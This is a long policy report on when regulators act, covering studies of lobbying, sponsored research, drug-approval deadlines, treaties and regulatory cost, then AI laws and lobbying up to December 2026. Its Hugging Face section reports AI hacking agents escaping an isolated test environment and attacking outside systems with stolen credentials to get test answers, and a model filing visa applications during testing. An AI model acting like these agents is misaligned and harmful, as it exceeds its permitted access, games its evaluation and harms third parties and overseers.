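Harms that a regulator prevented are harder still to count. No epidemic ever came out of a recombinant DNA laboratory, either because containment worked or because the experiments posed no such danger. The second explanation now looks more likely. In the late 1970s NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Nobody ran such a test for many other experiments, and because other countries adopted similar precautions, there is no large group of unregulated laboratories to compare with the regulated ones. Thalidomide is unusual in allowing such a comparison, because it was sold in West Germany but kept off the market in the United States.

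## Statistical studies of lobbying, deadlines, treaties and the cost of regulation

The comparison between West Germany and the United States over thalidomide was unplanned, but researchers can deliberately look for similar ones in records of hundreds of lenders, drugs or treaties. The larger numbers reduce the role of luck. The groups being compared may still differ in other ways, though, because companies choose whether to lobby and governments choose which treaties to sign.

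### Mortgage lenders that lobbied before 2008

In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) studied whether American lenders that lobbied the federal government also made riskier loans. They combined lobbying reports with the records of almost 9,000 mortgage lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. The reports name the bills a company lobbied on, so the researchers could separate lobbying on mortgage rules from lobbying on matters such as money laundering. The lobbying lenders they identified spent about half a billion dollars lobbying on mortgage issues between 1999 and 2006.

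The average loan was 1.97 times the borrower's yearly income. Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to income than other lenders in the same area and year, by 0.15 times the borrower's yearly income. For a household earning $60,000, that would add $9,000 to a loan of about $118,000. As these lenders spent more on lobbying, they also expanded faster and sold more of their loans to investors.

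In 2008, a larger share of borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where these lenders had grown most relative to other lenders. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) in that relative growth was associated with a share almost 1.5 percentage points higher.

Two other tests support the idea that the link is specific to lobbying on mortgage rules. Lenders that lobbied only on other financial issues did not make larger loans relative to borrowers' income. When states passed their own laws against abusive lending, lenders that spent more on lobbying cut back more than others, as one would expect if they had been taking more risk.

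The main weakness, which Igan and colleagues acknowledge, is that risky lenders have more reason to lobby, so risk-taking may have led to lobbying instead of the other way round. Some lenders may also have believed that house prices would keep rising, though then it is odd that they sold so many of their loans.

The paper reports that 93% of the bills to tighten lending rules from 1999 to 2006 never became law. Most of them would probably have failed without any lobbying, because Congress passes only a few per cent of all bills. The study is good evidence that the lenders with the most to lose from a rule lobbied hardest, but weaker evidence that their lobbying caused the crisis.

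### Elections and bank regulation

Politicians may also delay rules to please voters. *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation* (Müller, 2019) examined 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014. It is a working paper from the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Müller mainly measured the extra capital that regulators make banks hold against particular kinds of lending, such as mortgages. Raising this requirement makes those loans less attractive to banks and can slow a credit boom.

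Regulators never raised these requirements in the quarter before an election. The difference from other quarters was largest when the election was close and when credit was growing fast, which is when the requirements are most useful. Regulators didn't clearly make up for it after the election.

Müller found no sign that banks were responsible. The pattern was no stronger in countries where a few banks dominated the market or where former politicians sat on banks' boards, but it was stronger where the head of the central bank had worked in the finance ministry. He concluded that governments were protecting voters' access to credit. This would help explain why regulators in Dagher's historical cases rarely tightened rules during a boom, even without lobbying.

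The result depends on very few events. Regulators changed these requirements only 51 times in Müller's data. About 6% of the quarters were pre-election quarters, so about three changes would fall in them by chance. In *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation*, Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025) reproduced Müller's published figures. The pattern survived several changes of method but disappeared when they added more recent years. It may have been real only in the period Müller studied, or it may have been chance.

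### Company funding and research results

An industry can also influence a regulator by paying for the research the regulator reads. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pools 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the reviewers rated the evidence for this figure as low quality.

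Sponsored studies did as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so careless research does not explain the gap. The reviewers concluded that the checks must miss something. For example, a company can test its drug against too low a dose of a rival drug. An innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials they expect to succeed, but that would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did.

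More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those they funded with others.

*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser and colleagues, 2007) found a larger effect in 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) reports that the odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for the study. None of the 16 experiments paid for by industry alone was unfavourable to the drink, while 7 of the other 19 were.

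Those numbers are small, and three kinds of drink may not represent food in general. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites a broader analysis in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings.

*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of bacteria and fibre added to infant formula, found no significant link between funding source and outcomes. Of the industry-funded trials, 80% reached a positive conclusion, compared with 64% of the independently funded ones. That ratio, about 1.26, is almost the same as Cochrane's figure for drug results, but the 11 independent trials were too few to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

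This bias matters most where no regulator checks the company's evidence, as with the food ingredients that makers approve without notifying the FDA.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether the deadlines the FDA had accepted in return for user fees made drugs less safe. CTV News reported that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time.

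The researchers then counted how many drugs the companies later withdrew for safety reasons or had to sell with a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. This happened to 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% of the others.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which would make such approvals normal rather than rushed. In the FDA's own count, somewhat more of the near-deadline drugs had been withdrawn, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready.

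Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted his team had missed four or five black box warnings, and said many were also missing from the FDA's records. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

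Those rates represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If five of the 13 problems had occurred in the second group instead, the rates would have been 9% and 7%. A few disputed classifications could therefore remove most of the effect.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period and again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals and safety warnings. They suggested that reviewers short of time might neglect the final discussions about the label and how to manage a drug's risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this data set also contained errors and left out other likely causes, and they found no reliable link after correcting it. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was neutral.

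Reviewers can also approve an obviously good drug early, so the drugs they are still debating near the deadline may be riskier however long the review takes.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided this problem by studying dates with no legal force. Regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.64% of their approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues think regulators hurry to finish work before a break. If so, industry pressure is only one reason for rushed decisions, and abolishing the fees would not prevent all of them.

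Faster reviews also have benefits that these studies don't measure. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews under the fee law had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimates depend on assumptions about how much the new drugs helped, but they suggest that deadlines could make some approvals less safe and still benefit patients overall.

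### Which treaties change what countries do

The histories of weapons treaties raised the question of whether international rules have much effect. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tested this in 2022 in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 with stronger methods. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on human rights, the environment, security, the conduct of war and the sea mostly did not.

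Trade agreements are easier to uphold because each country gains from the others' compliance and can retaliate quickly against a country that cheats, for example by raising its own tariffs. Exporters also notice violations and complain to their governments. By contrast, a government that mistreats its own citizens usually does no direct harm to the other members of a human rights treaty, so they have less reason to act. Trade and finance treaties also often give businesses something they want, such as access to a market, while treaties on weapons or pollution mostly impose restrictions.

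Hoffman and colleagues also compared how governments had designed their treaties. Outside trade and finance, the only feature that seemed able to make a treaty more effective was a means of enforcement, such as penalties for breaking the rules. This agrees with the record of the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, who have no power to enforce the rules.

The finding on enforcement has an obvious weakness, because governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to obey. The general finding is also hard to test when almost every country joins a treaty, because researchers have few outsiders to compare with the members. This problem affects studies of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A treaty can also change the behaviour of countries that never join it, as the landmark bans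 on weapons may have done, so that members look no better than non-members.

The Montreal Protocol also shows that a treaty that is not mainly about trade can still work partly as a trade treaty. It banned members from trading the restricted chemicals with countries that had not joined, and the Chemical Weapons Convention later included a similar ban. Governments that want to control a new technology could do the same if the members control enough of the market for exclusion to hurt the countries that stay out.

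### New drugs after the 1962 law

The best-known estimate of the cost of oversight concerns the 1962 law that made American drug companies prove that their products worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the law to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on market size. He predicted that without the law, about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared over the rest of the decade. Companies introduced only about 16 a year. After allowing for the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, Peltzman judged that the law cost them as much as a tax of more than 5% on medicines.

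Critics objected that the number of new drugs had peaked in 1959 and was already falling when Congress passed the law. They also said Peltzman had counted a minor variation on an existing drug the same as a breakthrough, and the FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. A law that stopped companies from selling useless products, they argued, would reduce the total even if it blocked nothing of value.

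Peltzman's answer to the last point was that if doctors had often been misled before 1962, they would have learned from experience and stopped prescribing the worst drugs, and sales of those drugs would have fallen. He saw little sign of this. But for years doctors had prescribed many of the drugs that the FDA's later review found ineffective. Steady sales were therefore poor evidence that a drug worked, and Peltzman probably underestimated the law's benefits.

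Comparisons with Britain separate the law's effect from whatever else was slowing research. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The British decline shows that something other than American law was making drugs harder to discover, but the larger American decline suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. The comparison is imperfect because Britain began its own voluntary safety reviews after thalidomide.

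The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the new drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. He found 77 on sale only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. Some of the 77 were valuable, and American patients who needed them went without. Britain had far fewer disasters like thalidomide to fear after it began its own drug reviews, so it is hard to argue that every month of American delay was worthwhile.

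More recent work suggests that the standard of proof matters as much as whether there is one. Drug trials usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a treatment that doesn't work. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they found that accepting a chance of about 25% would be better. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, even 2.5% was too lenient. These results depend on how one weighs the two errors, a judgment Dahl thought experts should not make alone. But they show that a regulator could reduce the harm caused by requiring approval before sale without dropping the requirement.

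### Why American reactors became expensive

Nuclear power is the other standard example of costly oversight. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, most of them at MIT, broke the cost of American plants into dozens of parts, such as concrete, pipes and engineers' time, and traced each one. Later American reactors of a given design cost more than the first, although companies usually build a design more cheaply with practice.

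More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervision and engineering, rather than from reactor equipment. The researchers attributed about 30% to changes in technology and design, a category that includes new safety requirements. Engineers also changed designs for other reasons, so 30% is an upper limit on the direct effect of safety rules. Much of the rest came from poor productivity on building sites. In recent projects, some tasks took workers up to 13 times as long as the industry had expected.

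Regulation may also raise costs indirectly. If an inspector orders a change halfway through construction, workers stand idle, engineers redraw the plans and supervisors fill in more forms. The accounts record these costs as labour and management, even though a rule caused them. After the Three Mile Island accident, for example, the regulator demanded changes to plants that companies were already building. The true share could therefore be well above 30%, but cost accounts alone are not enough to determine how far above.

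In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that reactor construction costs had risen much more slowly in several countries than in the United States, and had fallen in South Korea. Korean utilities built the same few designs repeatedly under a national regulator. So licensing reactors does not by itself make them unaffordable, but changing the requirements during construction probably adds a lot to their cost. A regulator that exists before the first plant has a better chance of settling the requirements in advance, though it also knows less about what they should be.

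### What the numbers settle about timing

Almost all of these figures describe oversight that already exists. They provide good evidence that sponsorship is associated with more favourable results and that the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs, although the size of that reduction and the law's net cost remain in dispute. The evidence that elections delay bank rules is much weaker. None of the figures measures how often an industry has prevented a regulator from being created.

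Oversight produces the data that these studies rely on. Igan and colleagues could study lobbying only because a 1995 law made companies report it, and mortgages only because a 1975 law made lenders disclose them. Nobody can repeat their work for the bankers of the 1920s or the makers of patent medicines, because industries that faced less oversight left fewer records of how they avoided it.

The same mortgage data provide the closest test of early rules. North Carolina passed the first state law against abusive lending in 1999, and all but six states had one by 2007, before the worst of the crisis. At least some legislatures therefore passed rules against a profitable business before it collapsed. Loans were smaller relative to income where such a law was in force, so the laws appear to have restrained lending despite the federal exemption for national banks. However, the states that acted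 first may have had more cautious lenders or borrowers to begin with.

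## AI laws and public oversight bodies up to December 2026

American states have acted before Congress on AI, as they did on abusive mortgages. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026 and New York's will follow in January 2027, but neither lets an official stop a company from releasing a model. The European Union and China have given officials that power, though in both places it leaves out much of what AI companies do.

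### Money and binding rules, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI had a commercial interest in light regulation years before most people had heard of the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019, and in 2020 OpenAI began selling other firms access to GPT-3, an early large language model. It launched ChatGPT as a free service in November 2022 and added a paid version two months later.

The table shows the growth of the AI business alongside the rules. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The combined figure for 2026 comes from *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) by the writer Benjamin Todd, and the latest user number comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

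| Year | Money and users | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Microsoft's first investment; first sales of GPT-3 | None written for such models |
| 2022 | ChatGPT launched, November | None written for such models |
| 2023 | Paid ChatGPT, February; 100 million weekly users by November | China requires approval of public chatbots, August; US reporting order, October |
| 2024 | OpenAI's revenue reaches about $3.7 billion | EU adopts the AI Act |
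| 2025 | Annualised revenue: OpenAI over $20 billion, Anthropic about $9 billion | US order revoked, January; EU duties for general-purpose models begin, August |
| 2026 | Combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July; 1.2 billion weekly users by September | California's law in force, January; EU can enforce its duties, August |

The EU and the United States were both late if oversight had to be in place before the first sale. If it had to be in place before the industry became politically strong, the EU started early but finished late. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when OpenAI had very little revenue. But it could not enforce the Act against general-purpose models until OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in about $100 billion a year.

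Italy's data protection authority acted much faster. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The authority could act because European privacy law already covered any company that handles personal data, but that law gave it no power to regulate whether a model could help someone write malicious software.

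### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new model of this kind on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

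The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, try to make the model misbehave in tests, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission's AI Office enforces this chapter. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to impose a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if the developer refuses. Europe therefore has a public body that can take a frontier model off the market, but the Act does not require approval before sale, so the Commission has to find any problem after release.

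The European Commission has few people to enforce the AI Act. Michael Parekh's *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026), a commentary on New York Times reporting, puts the Commission's AI safety unit at about 40 people. The Commission appointed the Act's scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a release in Europe. The Commission wants Europe to have its own AI industry, and this aim could conflict with strict enforcement.

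The Act's history partly supports critics of early rules. The Commission wrote its proposal with narrower systems in mind, such as facial recognition, and legislators had to add the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The threshold of 10^25 operations may also become outdated. Training computation is easy to measure, but developers keep learning to build equally capable models with less of it. Legislators foresaw this and let the Commission change the threshold without a new law, which is roughly what Collingridge recommended.

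### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties apply to AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, among other uses, and to AI inside products such as medical devices. Companies must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. National authorities do most of the enforcement and can order a system off the market.

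These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, six days before the first deadline. It also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning apps that make fake nude images of real people.

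Supporters of the delay pointed out that companies were supposed to comply mainly by following technical standards, which the European standards bodies had not finished writing. Several governments had also not appointed the authorities that would enforce the duties. A small firm that sells recruitment software would have had to work out what the law required without finished standards, or pay consultants to do so. European companies also complained that they faced costs their American and Chinese rivals did not.

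Consumer and civil rights groups replied that people whom software turns down for a job or a loan would wait another 16 months for protection. Companies that had paid to prepare would gain nothing from it, and those that had not would learn that deadlines can be postponed. The delay also means the duties will cover fewer systems, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly.

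Some delay was justified because the standards were missing, and duties that companies cannot interpret help nobody. The Commission first proposed starting the duties when the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Legislators made those dates fixed to provide certainty, so the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready sooner. The delay is weak evidence about frontier AI because it did not affect the systemic-risk duties.

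### American states, and the attempts to override them

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. It gave no one the power to block a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The weaker law he signed in September 2025, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, protect employees who report dangers, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. The law defines incidents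 narrowly. For example, losing control of a model counts only if someone is injured or killed, although a separate clause covers some cases where a model deceives its developer.

In New York, as in California, legislators voted for a rule that could have kept a model off the market, and the governor turned it into a duty to disclose. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned unreasonably dangerous releases, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

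Even these laws were at risk of federal preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so California's took effect the next month.

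Members of Congress then offered federal AI rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would have set national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid differing state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have let the government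 block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws.

By December 2026, the leading proposals had changed again. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and all three would let the federal government block a dangerous model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
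| 2023 executive order | Revoked, January 2025 | Reports on training and safety tests | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reports | No |
| June 2026 executive order | In force but voluntary | Up to 30 days' access before release | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Evaluation by independent bodies, no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if passed |
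| MONITOR Act | Bill | A licence for each advanced model | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testers inside companies, binding safety standards | Yes, if passed |

Under the June order, the government asks companies to let it assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Outsiders cannot judge how thorough the assessments are, because the White House has not published the testing framework it completed in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials may have more influence than the order formally gives them. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

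The SAFE draft goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the draft became law. Its sponsors did not publish an outline until 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy is its only Republican backer.

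Neither chamber has voted on any of the three bills. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then be in control, which may help, but Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

### China, Britain and the United Nations

China's rules came comparatively early. From August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's launch, a company had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Baidu and several competitors opened theirs to everyone at the end of that month, after getting approval, so a binding rule was in place before these products' general release. The internet regulator can also order a company to suspend a service.

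Chinese regulators had some advantages. They could watch ChatGPT in use abroad before Chinese companies had anything similar to sell, and the government's crackdown on internet firms in 2020 and 2021 had left the companies unable to resist. But the assessments mainly check whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable, and the rules exempt models that companies use only internally. The regulator is also part of a government that badly wants the companies to succeed, although it is independent of the companies themselves.

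In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app, and exempts technology already public. The controls could block transfers to other countries but not releases within China.

Britain has had a public institute for testing frontier models since 2023, now called the AI Security Institute. It tests them by agreement with the developers and has no legal power to delay a release. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" between governments on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, commits Britain to pursuing the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027.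 Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has indicated the compact should come before a British AI bill.

A week earlier, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called on governments to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The UN cannot enforce this deadline, and governments are about to miss its deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

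### Hugging Face as a triggering disaster

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and found that they had reached five of its customers' datasets.

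In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, warned of the underlying problem, which is that an AI system might earn a high score in ways its designers never intended. Ignorance of it therefore explains little of the lack of oversight in 2026.

The incident's effect on Congress is hard to separate from work already under way. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, but he and Trahan had been working on legislation since April. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, responded directly with a bill to require kill switches, but Parekh reports that Lieu could not get enough interest. Pressure had grown by September, when two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pushing for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But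 Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, and the chairman of the main House committee on the subject expected no vote until 2027.

The White House acted after a much smaller incident. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. The government processed none of them. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force only days old, declared that AI companies must report and fix such incidents (Aydogan, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that ignore it. The task force has since relied on a nonbinding accord with the leading developers (Political Wire, *Trump AI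 Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

California took the strongest action. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September and sued on 16 November, less than four months after the company disclosed the attack. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, then admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

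Bonta is using general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations in ways that produce a far larger sum, and Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices. More important, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models, which no American regulator can do. But OpenAI would have to lose the case first, and it can contest it for years.

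By early December 2026, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, so Congress had not been slow by historical standards. It passed the food and meat laws of 1906 four months after *The Jungle* came out as a book, and the drug law of 1938 about eight months after the elixir deaths. China passed its food safety law five months after the melamine scandal became public. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after the rescue of AIG, and the Securities Act more than three years after the crash of 1929.

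These disasters all led to laws. The derivatives losses of 1994 were also visible and expensive, but Congress passed none of the resulting bills. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and cost the public very little, so it may not lead to a law either. As with the elixir deaths, however, Congress already had bills to work from.

### What the existing rules can stop

| Technology | First sale | First credible warning | First body able to stop it | What prompted that body | What later changed it |
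|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI in the EU | 2020 | By 2016 | Privacy authorities, already in place; European Commission, 2026 | The Commission's plan of 2021, extended after ChatGPT | High-risk duties postponed, 2026 |
| Frontier AI in the US | 2020 | By 2016 | None; courts can act after a lawsuit | Not applicable | Reporting order revoked, 2025; state disclosure laws, 2026 and 2027 |
| Public chatbots in China | 2023 | By 2016 | Internet regulator, 2023 | ChatGPT's success abroad and fear of forbidden content | Export controls proposed, 2026 |
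| Frontier AI in Britain | 2020 | By 2016 | Privacy regulator, already in place; none for safety | Not applicable | AI bill put off, 2026 |

AI is therefore subject to some rules. Developers in California must publish safety plans and keep to them, and a company that lies about its tests can face a fine. Such rules can do good, since California's investigators could hardly have compared 80 incidents with 27 if OpenAI had disclosed none. But they resemble the American drug law of 1906, which punished false labels but let dangerous medicines stay on sale. A state official who found a safety plan alarming could say so publicly or ask the attorney general to sue, but the model would stay on the market in the meantime.

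A power to block releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because the models involved were still being tested. American drug law had a similar gap before 1962. It kept thalidomide off the market but let Merrell give the drug to doctors for trials. To close the same gap for AI, the SAFE draft would have government staff test models before companies use them, even internally. Such testing might have exposed the weak isolation at OpenAI, but the agents escaped during the kind of hacking test that government evaluators would also need to run.

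## Lobbying, campaign money and public opinion on AI

Olson's theory predicts that a few AI companies will organise politically long before the people their products might harm. American disclosure laws make this prediction partly testable, because companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government, and political committees must report what they spend on elections.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

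People often confuse three measures of this spending. The narrowest is what each company reports for itself. The table includes Meta for comparison, although Meta also lobbies about social media, taxes and many other issues.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.8 million | $0.7 million | $24.4 million |
| 2025 | About $3.0 million | About $3.1 million | About $26.3 million |
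| First half of 2026 | $2.2 million | $3.5 million | About $13.0 million |

The 2026 figures for the two AI companies come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying and OpenAI $1.2 million, both records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). These sums are growing fast but remain tiny for companies of this size. At July's revenue rate, the two together take in within half an hour what they spent on federal lobbying in six months.

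A second measure is what outside lobbying firms earn from AI work. These firms report one fee per client each quarter and don't have to split it by topic. Any total for AI therefore includes the full value of contracts that mention AI, even if the client mainly cares about something else. Adding these fees to the spending that companies report themselves can also count the same money twice, because a company's report should already include what it pays outside firms.

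The latest figures for AI companies' lobbying spending differ, possibly because of double counting. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23% from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but The Next Web's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million.

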